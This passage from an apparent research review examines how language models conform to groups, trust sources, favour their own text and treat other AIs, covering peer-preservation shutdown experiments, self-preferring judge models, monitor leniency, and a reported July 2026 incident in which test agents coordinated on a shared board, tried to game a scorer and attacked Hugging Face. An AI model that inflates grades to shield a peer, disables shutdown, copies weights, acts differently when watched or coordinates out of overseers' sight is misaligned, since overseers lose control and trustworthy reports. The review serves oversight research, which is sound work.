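In Asch's experiments, one other person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. In Soffer and colleagues' tests of language models, changing one of seven unlabelled answers to the correct one left average conformity about the same, at 14.1 per cent. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, and five smaller ones conformed more. The smaller models mostly stopped giving the wrong answer only when the correct answers approached or reached a majority.

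When participants had group labels, an ally from the majority's own group changed little, but an ally from the other group strengthened whatever effect the majority already had. For example, a model in Group Blue was more likely to follow six wrong Blues when a Green participant contradicted them than when a seventh Blue agreed with them. One human who gave the right answer against six AI assistants had a similar but weaker effect. Conformity rose from 17.4 to 20.0 per cent, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

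Soffer and colleagues call this behaviour non-rational. It is surprising given Asch's result, but it fits the theory of salience fairly well, since a group distinction should matter more when opinions divide along it. When seven Blues agree, there is no other group to contrast them with, but when six Blues say C and a Green says B, opinions divide exactly along group lines. They would not if the dissenter were Blue. If this account is right, an outgroup dissenter who gives a different wrong answer should backfire just as much. Soffer and colleagues did not test this, since their allies were always correct.

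They warn of a case in which several AI reviewers approve a code change, a human reviewer objects, and an AI agent decides which comments to act on. The experiment makes that risk plausible, but the human's objection added less than three percentage points to conformity. The objection also came from a stranger with no stated authority, whereas a company can tell the agent that a human reviewer's objection is final.

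### Reasoning before the answer

The figures above come from models that had to reply with a single letter. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning first, conformity without labels halved, to 6.7 per cent. It was 8.1 per cent with an AI majority and 7.4 per cent with a human one, a difference that was no longer significant. A lone human who gave the right answer now slightly reduced conformity to a wrong AI majority, from 8.1 to 6.9 per cent.

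Soffer and colleagues conclude that when models use reasoning, the majority's group largely stops mattering, apart from a small remaining effect of the colour labels. This holds for AI and human peers but is too strong for model families. Models still followed a wrong majority from their own family more often than one of GPT models (8.1 against 4.7 per cent), a difference about as large as that between Blue and Green majorities (8.0 against 4.8 per cent). Both differences are clearly significant. The family difference does not appear in the researchers' summary because the summary compares each majority with the unlabelled rate, which lies between the two family rates.

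Reasoning also costs money, and a company that processes millions of requests may turn it off for routine ones. Soffer and colleagues cite research in which reasoning made models less willing to accept the majority's answer even when it was correct, so some of the gain may come from models becoming harder to persuade in general.

### Why human outsiders escape the penalty

Models heavily discounted Green and GPT majorities but not human ones, and Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that developers train assistants to take human input seriously, which offsets the penalty for being an outsider. The other is that models may already treat unlabelled study participants as human, so the label "human" would add no information.

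The second explanation can account for the similarity between the human and unlabelled rates, but not for why models followed a human majority almost three times as often as a Green one, because that comparison doesn't involve the unlabelled participants. Something about the word "human" therefore seems to keep models from treating people like other outsiders. The cause could be deference training, or training text that associates people with reliable answers. The experiment can't separate these because all 12 models had already been through assistant training.

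The results partly support prediction 7, that a model's favouritism will shrink or vanish when the outsiders are people. The gap between ingroup and outgroup majorities was 12.2 points when the groups were colours, 9.5 when they were model families and 5.6 when they were AI and humans. The gap shrank but did not vanish, whereas GPT-4o-mini's bias vanished in Wang and colleagues' allocation task.

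### Credentials and experts

Labels can also be evidence of how reliable a source is. Soffer and colleagues tested this by replacing the groups with safety credentials, describing participants as, for example, "safety-audited" or "unaudited". When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, models followed a wrong majority 19.6 per cent of the time if it had the credential and 6.2 per cent of the time if it didn't. Models that were told they lacked the credential still followed those who had it (18.9 per cent) more than those who, like them, lacked it (11.8 per cent).

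Membership mattered too, since models with the credential followed the uncredentialed majority only 2.9 per cent of the time. But when reputation and membership conflicted, the models followed reputation. Passing a safety audit has little to do with knowing science, and the models could not check whether anyone had passed one, so whoever writes the labels can influence the models' answers.

Expertise has a similar effect, and it can favour humans. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and morality. The prompt said that the user had asked one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or language models, who had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time.

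The models gave the wrong answer far more often when nine experts had given it than when nine language models had. On the reading questions, they did so 36.5 per cent of the time after the experts' answers and 16.0 per cent after the language models' answers. The figures were 39.0 and 15.5 per cent for reasoning, and 63.9 and 38.7 per cent for moral questions. Unlike Soffer and colleagues, Bajaj and Tiganj kept questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, which made up about 11 per cent of the reading questions. The nine language models therefore added only about 5 percentage points of error on the reading questions, and the experts about 25.

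Friends did no better than language models, so being human was not what made the experts persuasive. For one model, Llama 3.3, the researchers could see how probable it considered each answer. On reading questions, nine wrong experts typically multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 2,900, nine language models by 40 and nine friends by 10. (Even a large multiple often left the answer unchanged, because the model had started out nearly certain.)

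In a second experiment, the models being tested saw contradictory answers from one human and one language model. They usually kept their original answer. When they changed it, they adopted a human expert's answer 91 per cent of the time on reading questions, 95 per cent on reasoning and 81 per cent on morality. If the human was a friend, they adopted the language model's answer more often, and the friend's only 40, 38 and 28 per cent of the time.

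Bajaj and Tiganj's results agree with those of Soffer and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. In both studies, models gave an AI source at least as much weight as a person with no stated expertise. Neither study compared a human expert with an AI expert, so we don't know how much of the human experts' advantage would remain in that comparison.

### Stated trust and actual choices

A model may also express trust in one source and then rely on another. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, first asked eight models from 2024 to rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100. Calling the algorithm an "expert algorithm" raised its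 ratings, and calling it an "LLM agent" lowered them. If the models favoured other language models, one would expect the "LLM agent" label to raise the ratings.

The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by each source, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One source had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and each was the more accurate one in half of the trials. Most of the models now leaned towards the algorithm, so their bets did not match their stated trust. When the task was to predict students' performance, for example, they bet on the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time.

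In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both parts with newer models, from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 generations, and got different results. The average difference in stated trust was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than their predecessors had. They also bet on the better source more reliably, and their remaining preference for algorithms was small and of borderline significance. Findings about older models may therefore not hold for newer ones, and even the direction of an effect may change.

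### Descriptions written by people and by models

In the experiments described so far, a label identified the source. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gave models only the text, without labels. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films that already had human-written descriptions. The same models then saw both descriptions of each item and recommended one, for example as a product to buy or a paper to include in a literature review. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

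Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI-written description.

| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
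| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The AI descriptions may have been better, so Laurito and colleagues compare the models' choices with people's and count only the difference as bias. By that measure, the bias is large for products, moderate for papers, and small or absent for films.

The measure somewhat overstates the difference, because the people's percentages count "no preference" answers in the total, while the models' percentages leave out cases without a clear choice. An earlier version of the paper, Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI-AI Bias* (2024), prints counts that give the same 29 per cent for GPT-3.5's product descriptions (94 out of 322 choices). Leaving out the "no preference" answers raises this to 34 per cent. The gap for products is far too large for this to explain it, but the smaller gap for papers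 is less secure. The models also wrote the film summaries from the title and year alone, so these may have differed from the human ones in content as well as style.

Laurito and colleagues call the pattern implicit discrimination against humans, by analogy with employers who reject an application because of the name on it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used their data to check whether each model preferred its own writing. It hardly did. Models chose products described by their own model 78.8 per cent of the time and products described by other models 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage of a model's own text was 1.9 points (interval −0.8 to 4.6), and the data would almost certainly have revealed an advantage of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 per cent of the time. (Żatuchin runs a company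 that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.)

This makes it unlikely that the models treated only their own model as the ingroup, but a model that favoured all AI would produce the same figures. Researchers have to vary the label and the text separately to distinguish favouritism towards AI from a preference for a style. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) did this with literary passages. AI judges chose the AI text 64.1 per cent of the time when the labels were swapped to present it as human, and the paper concludes that they strongly favour content they believe to be human. People had the same bias, choosing the AI text 47.8 per cent of the time with truthful labels and 61.5 per cent with swapped ones. Describing the author as "an award-winning AI" did not remove the effect.

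A preference for style therefore seems to explain Laurito and colleagues' results better. If the models had favoured AI authorship itself, an AI label should have helped a text, at least in literature. Żatuchin also cites research in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. Laurito and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that human writing sometimes carries signs of class, nationality or other identities that models are already biased against.

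If buyers' assistants prefer AI prose, for whatever reason, someone selling a bicycle has to use an AI to write the advertisement or lose sales, which Laurito and colleagues compare to a tax. The remedy, however, depends on the reason. Hiding labels, as Del Giudice and colleagues suggest for teams of agents, would do nothing here because the texts were unlabelled. A developer could instead have the assistant extract the facts from every advertisement into a standard form and compare those.

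### Games against another model or a copy

A partner's label can also affect whether a model cooperates. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which grew by 60 per cent and was then split equally between the two. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

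The effect of the name depended on the instructions. When both players were told to put the common good first, all four models gave less on average to a supposed copy than to an unnamed AI, by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. When both were told to maximise their own points, the models gave a copy 2.0 to 3.3 points more. With neutral instructions, the difference was at most about half a point.

The selfish players' behaviour makes more sense as a response to what they expected the partner to do than as favouritism towards their own model, which would have led to more giving in every case. A player who contributes one point gets back only 0.8, so a selfish player should normally contribute nothing. But if the partner is a copy that makes the same choice, each contributes a point and gets back 1.6. A model that expects its copy to make the same choice can therefore cooperate for selfish reasons.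 This doesn't explain why the players with cooperative instructions gave less. Long and Teplica suggest that these players may have been wary of defection, but say they don't really know the cause.

The results also changed with the prompts. In a second version, the researchers reworded them, stopped reminding the models of their opponent each round, and no longer asked for reasons. No average difference then exceeded 1.3 points, and the extra giving by selfish players mostly disappeared or reversed. The reminders may have caused some of the original effect, because Sonnet 4 sometimes treated them as a hint. In one game, one of its responses included a complaint about a "SEVENTH reminder".

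In a third version, four real copies of the same model played together. With cooperative instructions, Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 now gave more when told the others were copies, by up to 2.5 and 1.5 points, while Llama 4 gave less with selfish instructions. So the evidence doesn't show that models generally cooperate better with copies of themselves. Long and Teplica never told a model that its partner was human, so their games can't show a preference for AI over people either.

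*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) did include human opponents, in a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is closest to two thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and players who continue this reasoning end up at 0. The researchers told models that they were playing either humans or other AI models, so a lower guess against AI would mean that the model expected AI to reason further. The paper concludes that models rank themselves above humans in rationality, but a model could hold this belief about ability without being any more generous or loyal to AI.

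### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the conflict comes from what the word "human" implies in each prompt. The labels "human participant" and "friend" don't imply expertise, and models gave such people no more weight than an AI, or less. But models followed a "domain expert" even when the expert was wrong. The literary labels fit this pattern too, since many people regard human authors as the authority on literature. Researchers could test this by giving human and AI sources the same titles, comparing an expert AI with an expert human and an ordinary AI with an ordinary human.

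The prompts also differ in whether they place the model in a group. Soffer and colleagues told the model that it was an AI assistant "like" some of the participants. Bajaj and Tiganj only reported what other language models had answered, so a model had to infer for itself that these were its own kind. Their study is therefore better evidence about perceived credibility than about group membership. Soffer and colleagues' credential experiment varied both credibility and group membership, and found that each had an effect.

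These studies also did not include the newest models in Chen's allocation experiment, which no longer favoured insiders because of a label alone. Those models still copied whatever their group had done before, so they might conform to a unanimous majority, whatever its label.

For oversight, the safest assumption is that being human may not be enough to make a model listen to a reviewer. Developers could state the reviewer's role and authority in the prompt, but a model that defers to any claimed expert is easy to deceive, so the system would also have to verify who is speaking. Soffer and colleagues recommend having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. Others could still talk the agent out of a correct answer, but the first answer would be on record, so overseers could check whose objections had changed the agent's answer.

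## Experiments on models asked to judge or shut down other models

Companies increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, because people cannot read everything that agents produce. An AI monitor may grade another model's work, look for misconduct in its logs or recommend shutting it down. If models favoured one another, this oversight could fail unnoticed. Some experiments have given models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, and others have tested whether models that grade answers favour their own.

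### Protecting a peer from shutdown

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published the best-known shutdown experiments in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They gave eight models routine tasks at a fictional company, such as grading another agent's answers or clearing files from a server. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Doing the task properly would get the other agent shut down or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, deleted. Nobody asked the model to protect this other agent, which the researchers call its peer.

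The model learned about the peer from a record of their past dealings. According to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, the record covered 47 rounds of games about trust and sharing. In it, a good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral peer 5.2 and a bad peer 2.1. The researchers chose games because they were unrelated to the task, so the model was less likely to think the peer mattered to its work.

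All eight models sometimes protected their peer through misconduct. They misreported its performance, disabled the shutdown process, complied only when told that people were watching, or copied the peer's weights elsewhere without permission. Rates reached 99 per cent in some conditions. Models protected good peers most, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

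The highest rates come from particular combinations of model, task and history, so they are not typical. For misreporting, the researchers also subtracted the inflated grades that a model gives anyway:

protective misreporting = (share of inflated grades when a low grade means shutdown) − (share when the policy does not mention shutdown)

For example, a model that inflates 30 per cent of a peer's grades when the peer is threatened with shutdown, and 10 per cent otherwise, has a rate of 20 per cent, the difference between the two. This shows that the threat changes the model's grading, but not that the model grades differently because the peer is an AI. To test that, researchers have to include a comparison in which the model grades a person who faces a similar threat.

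### A human employee in the peer's place

A separate team made that comparison in a replication posted online in 2026. They first reran the original scenarios on five of the models and again found more misconduct on behalf of peers with a better history. Then, with four models, they kept the shared history the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. The team concluded that the behaviour "does not appear to reflect an AI-specific in-group loyalty".

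The models seem to have distinguished the human version from the original. Another model that read their reports identified the subject as a person at least 99.8 per cent of the time in the human version and as an AI at least 95.7 per cent of the time in the original.

This result is the most informative on whether AI systems side with one another, because loyalty to AI should have made the models less protective of a person. The replication's text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history, but a table gives 100 for the replication and 50 for the original (the columns may be swapped). The result is not very precise, because with 50 runs on each side and rates near 50 per cent, a single comparison has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, or 14 with 100 runs. A large preference for AI therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected.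 The comparison also covers only tasks that involve a grade, since a person has no weights to copy.

The result does not rule out every kind of group loyalty either. The human and the AI were both colleagues the model had a history with, so it may have treated both as members of one team, much as former outsiders come to be seen as members of Gaertner and Dovidio's common ingroup. An experimenter could test this by threatening an employee and an agent of a rival company. But the effect of past cooperation also fits a simpler explanation, that the model responds to how an individual has behaved. In Chen's allocation experiment, the stronger models likewise preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider.

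The result is only partly reassuring for oversight. A model that shields people as readily as it shields other AIs isn't favoring AIs over people, but its grades are still unreliable when they have consequences. This is a problem both for managers who use AI to assess staff and for developers who use it to assess AI agents.

### Model size, reasoning and training

The replication team also tested five models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 2 to 397 billion parameters. Misconduct generally declined with size, though not at every step. Some of what looks like protection in small models may be failure to follow instructions, because the smallest model read its peer's record in only about 46 per cent of runs before the team added a reminder.

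More reasoning increased misconduct by Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect on Kimi K3. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning halved conformity. Written reasoning may be more useful for detecting misconduct than for preventing it. In 99 per cent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its reasoning included both an acknowledgement of a conflict with its instructions and a justification. A person or program monitoring the reasoning could have caught this.

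To see where the behaviour comes from, the team compared three stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish intermediate versions. The total hardly changed, with the rates for the four kinds of misconduct adding up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent. But copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while complying only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. Anyone checking only for copied weights would have thought that training was solving the problem. The team could not test the model before its assistant training because it couldn't use tools at that stage, so it is still unclear whether the tendency comes from human writing or from later training.

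Individual rates may not be stable over time either. The replication's figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. When Potter's team reran that model with their original set-up, they also got different results, possibly because Google had changed the model.

### Do the scenarios invite the behaviour?

Critics think the results may have more to do with how the researchers built the experiment than with cooperation between AI systems. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports their suggestion that the models recognised a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect models trained on human text to be protective, as people are. The scenarios give the critics' view some support. A record of weeks of trust between partners, followed by a document about shutting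 one of them down, begins like a familiar kind of story. Prediction 8, that a model's choices will follow what the scene suggests, implies that the model will continue the story.

Potter replied that the team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation" and that the name only describes the outcome. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Berkeley researchers, also explicitly takes no position on whether models have consciousness or intentions. These statements answer the complaint that the researchers treat models as people, but not the complaint that the scenarios invite the behaviour.

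The team has a better answer to the second complaint. According to Kahn, researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped scheming against their own shutdown once prompts no longer stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The follow-up includes versions that omit a general instruction to plan and keep working, versions that name real AI companies, and versions in which the shared history consists of chats about subjects like the weather and astronomy. The team also tested two agents in software that companies use, and Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's weights there.

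In 16 of the runs with that software, agents inspected the weights file closely enough to find that it was almost entirely zeros. The researchers saw no major change in the agents' behaviour. This is weak evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they believe the scenario is real, but it doesn't rule out role-play, since a model could play a role while knowing the scenario is fake.

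A model might also copy weights to protect company property, just as an employee told to clear a server might first back up anything that looks expensive. The follow-up therefore includes a version in which company policy makes clear that nobody needs the files, and another in which a customer database of about the same size replaces the weights. If a model saved the weights more often than the database, protecting company property would not fully explain its behavior.

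Rundong Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, tested four models independently of Potter's team and found that merely mentioning a peer can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. Mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's resistance from 1 to 43 per cent of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2 to 83 per cent. Kahn quotes Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning that its peer would "lose its partner". A model continuing a story about two partners would write much the same, so the quote doesn't establish loyalty. Yang's models ranged from overriding the shutdown to refusing openly to complying fully, so the behaviour isn't universal.

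### Choosing between an AI and a human partner

Potter's team also designed a more direct test of loyalty, in which a model must choose between an AI peer and a human partner. The model has to clear a server and has room to save only one file, either the peer's weights or a file belonging to the human. It has the same history with both, 47 rounds of games and a trust score of 9.5. The human's file is a research dataset in one version and personal documents, including visa and tax records, in two others.

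The supplement to the follow-up describes the design of this test but doesn't include the rates. According to the supplement, models found a way to save both files in some runs, so the researchers added the third version to prevent this. Saving both is hard to reconcile with a preference for AI over people.

Even if a model consistently saved the weights, that would not prove such a preference, because the losses are unequal. The peer would lose everything it needs to run, while the human would lose documents that may be replaceable, so a model could save the weights because it judged that loss to be worse. But the documents take up a tiny fraction of the space that the weights need, so a model trying to free up storage has a reason to save the documents instead. A fairer test would threaten both partners with the same loss, such as a project file of equal size.

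The follow-up also varies whether the peer seems to come from the model's own family, another company's family, an open model's family or an invented one. This matters because a model could favour its own family without favouring AI over people. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides some evidence that models favour their own family. It measured how considerately five models treated other models in seven settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own families than for others.

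Opus 4.8 also helped less when it had more to lose by helping, as did many of Chen's agents. Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured behaviour that looks like concern and could not establish that concern caused it. They warn that such concern could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate, but they are unsure whether it played a part when agents helped one another in a real incident involving the company Hugging Face.

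### Models that grade their own answers

Developers routinely use models as "judges" to score other models' answers, while shutdown decisions are comparatively rare. Researchers have long suspected these judges of self-preference, or scoring their own output too highly. An early paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, investigated whether judges do this because they recognise their own writing.

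Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. Puig-Hall, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) identified another problem, which is that judges are bad at grading answers to questions they cannot answer correctly themselves. The resulting mistakes can look like self-preference even though the judge would make them with anyone's answers. They estimate that correcting for this could remove 89.6 per cent of the measurement error. Across 37,448 queries, only 51 per cent of the original findings remained statistically significant after the correction.

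Some self-preference remains under stricter measurement. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgments. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses both human labels and six unrelated judges as its standard, and finds that most judges favour models related to them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, also finds a positive bias in nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

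Other tests found little or no self-preference. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models revise text under instructions that a program could check. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a GPT judge gave descriptions by an agent built on the same model an average score of 0.48, while a Gemini judge gave them 0.58. Judges may have less room for bias when answers are easy to check, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some researchers have found strong self-preference in coding.

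### Leniency, style or recognition

General leniency explains little of the remaining self-preference. A judge that scores every model generously will also score itself generously, but the medical study still found self-preference after accounting for this.

Familiar style explains more of judges' preference for their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures how predictable each answer is to the judge. On average, judges gave each successive piece of text a probability of about 50 per cent if their own family had written it and 25 per cent if another family had (log-probabilities of −0.69 and −1.38). Allowing for predictability cut the estimated family preference by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still significant. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that familiarity does not fully explain the bias. Among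 the most predictable answers, its self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 for coding but only 1.03 for medical questions.

In the same study, judges favoured their own coding answers most when they recognised them. But a judge presumably recognises its writing by its style, so the effects of recognition and style are hard to separate. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made answers harder to recognise by replacing a few words with synonyms, and self-preference fell. Paraphrasing the answers completely could even reverse it. Both changes also made the text less familiar, so the results don't show whether recognition or familiarity mattered.

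Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem by having models select text instead of writing it. Each of ten models chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. A simple program could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

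Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the other judges also scored some of these selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was. They also left out two judges that used two neighbouring scores for at least 81 per cent of their ratings on every criterion. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

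The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges rated the selections labelled as their own higher. A label can therefore produce bias even when the judge has no familiar writing to recognise. This resembles the effect of Tajfel's arbitrary groups, but the label also tells a judge that it has already picked these sentences, so it may rate them higher to be consistent.

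More explicit labels do not always increase the bias. In the medical study, showing judges the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. A name may prompt a judge to be careful. The model's reputation may also influence the judgment, which is why Chae and colleagues avoided names.

Familiar style is the best-supported explanation for the bias when judges do not know who wrote each text, and labels can add a separate bias when they do. Neither amounts to loyalty to AI in general. Chae and colleagues had no selections labelled as human, and a judge that favours familiar prose would also favour a person who wrote that way. The bias still matters for oversight, because a judge that overlooks faults in familiar work does the same damage as one that overlooks them out of loyalty.

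### What an overseer should test for

*Context Over Content* (2026) used ordinary grading to test whether a monitor becomes more lenient when its verdict has consequences. Qwen2.5-72B normally rejected 38.7 per cent of incorrect answers. That rate fell by about 6 percentage points when it was told that the verdict could lead to retraining, and by 5 points when the stated consequence was decommissioning. The incorrect answers came from Llama and GPT-4o-mini, so favouritism towards other Qwen models cannot explain the shift.

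An overseer could plant known faults in some work and have the monitor check it three times in separate conversations. The first time, nothing would depend on the verdict. The second time, an AI would face shutdown, and the third time, a person would face dismissal. Then:

own-kind effect = (extra faults missed when an AI is at risk) − (extra faults missed when a person is at risk)

Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 faults when nothing depends on the result and 70 when an AI is at risk. If it also catches 70 when a person is at risk, the own-kind effect is zero and the monitor is reluctant to harm either. Switching to a monitor from another model family may not help, because it may be just as reluctant. The overseer could instead hide the consequences from the monitor, or have it report faults while someone else decides what to do about them. If the monitor catches 88 when a person is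 at risk, the own-kind effect is 18 faults, and a human reviewer would be the better remedy.

Overseers need a separate test to tell whether a monitor's bias comes from the style of the text or from its label. They can give the monitor work by models from its own family and from others, with true labels, false labels and no labels. If the bias comes from the text, hiding the labels won't remove it, but using a judge from another family might. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers* counts only the lower of two judges' scores, so that neither judge can inflate a result alone. This works less well if both judges are reluctant to mark down other models, and they may be, since all eight models in Potter's study protected their peers.

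The test should use the exact instructions the monitor will have in practice. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which resistance to shutdown depended on how clear and strong the instruction to allow it was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules.

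An overseer should also record open refusals separately from covert misconduct. When Claude Haiku 4.5 declines to grade a peer, a person can take over the task, but an inflated grade looks like any other pass. To catch inflated grades, people need to recheck a random sample of the work the monitor has approved, with extra attention to scores just above the shutdown threshold.

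## Group identity among AI agents in real use

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had first built up a shared history on their own, whereas in peer-preservation tests researchers invent the history that a model shares with its peer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents dealt with one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents wrote before acting. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day as theirs.

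### A message board that nobody planned

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents stuck on them noticed traces of other agents in a shared system and began leaving notes there. One agent that found the notes wrote, "We've found other agents!"

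Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Most were trying to get a passing score on a task they could not do. They had worked out the answers early on, but they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong route. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed just by submitting the answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for information about this scorer.

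The board soon had a hierarchy. The agent that started it handed its notes to a later agent that had the same task but was allowed to use more computing. While this successor was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

The agents also developed rules for shared property. An "owner" was responsible for a file or a job, a "hold" meant others should wait, and a "veto" blocked a plan. In one case, a team's file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well in another case, where an agent gave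 the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. By 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the practice, which continued after the agents that started it were gone.

Deleting the messages does not necessarily end such a group. On 6 July, two days before these agents set up their board, OpenAI had replaced the system that held an earlier board, which wiped all of that board's messages. OpenAI reports that agents had been using improvised channels in training since May, and that over one training run they shared more and more significant information this way. The tendency to use such channels therefore came partly from the model, not only from the messages.

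### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little budget left or were "poisoned", the agents' word for having seen an answer in a way they thought the scorer would penalize. One volunteer could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agreed to a dangerous test and promised to report back, but never did. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

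Recruiters also applied pressure. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run a test that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but "continuity and fairness says go". The investigators think it probably ran the test but did not confirm this.

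In Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack*, Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher who did not take part in the investigation, expressed surprise at how altruistic the agents were. However, many of the agents that volunteered had little to lose. One that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the value to the others.

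The expectation of favours in return does not fully explain why agents volunteered either. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so nobody can repay it for information that reaches the board afterwards. Some agents kept helping anyway, unlike the participants in Karp and colleagues' experiment. Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades and noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Their behaviour looks more like the default generosity that Yamagishi and Mifune described.

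### Why nearly everyone joined the attack

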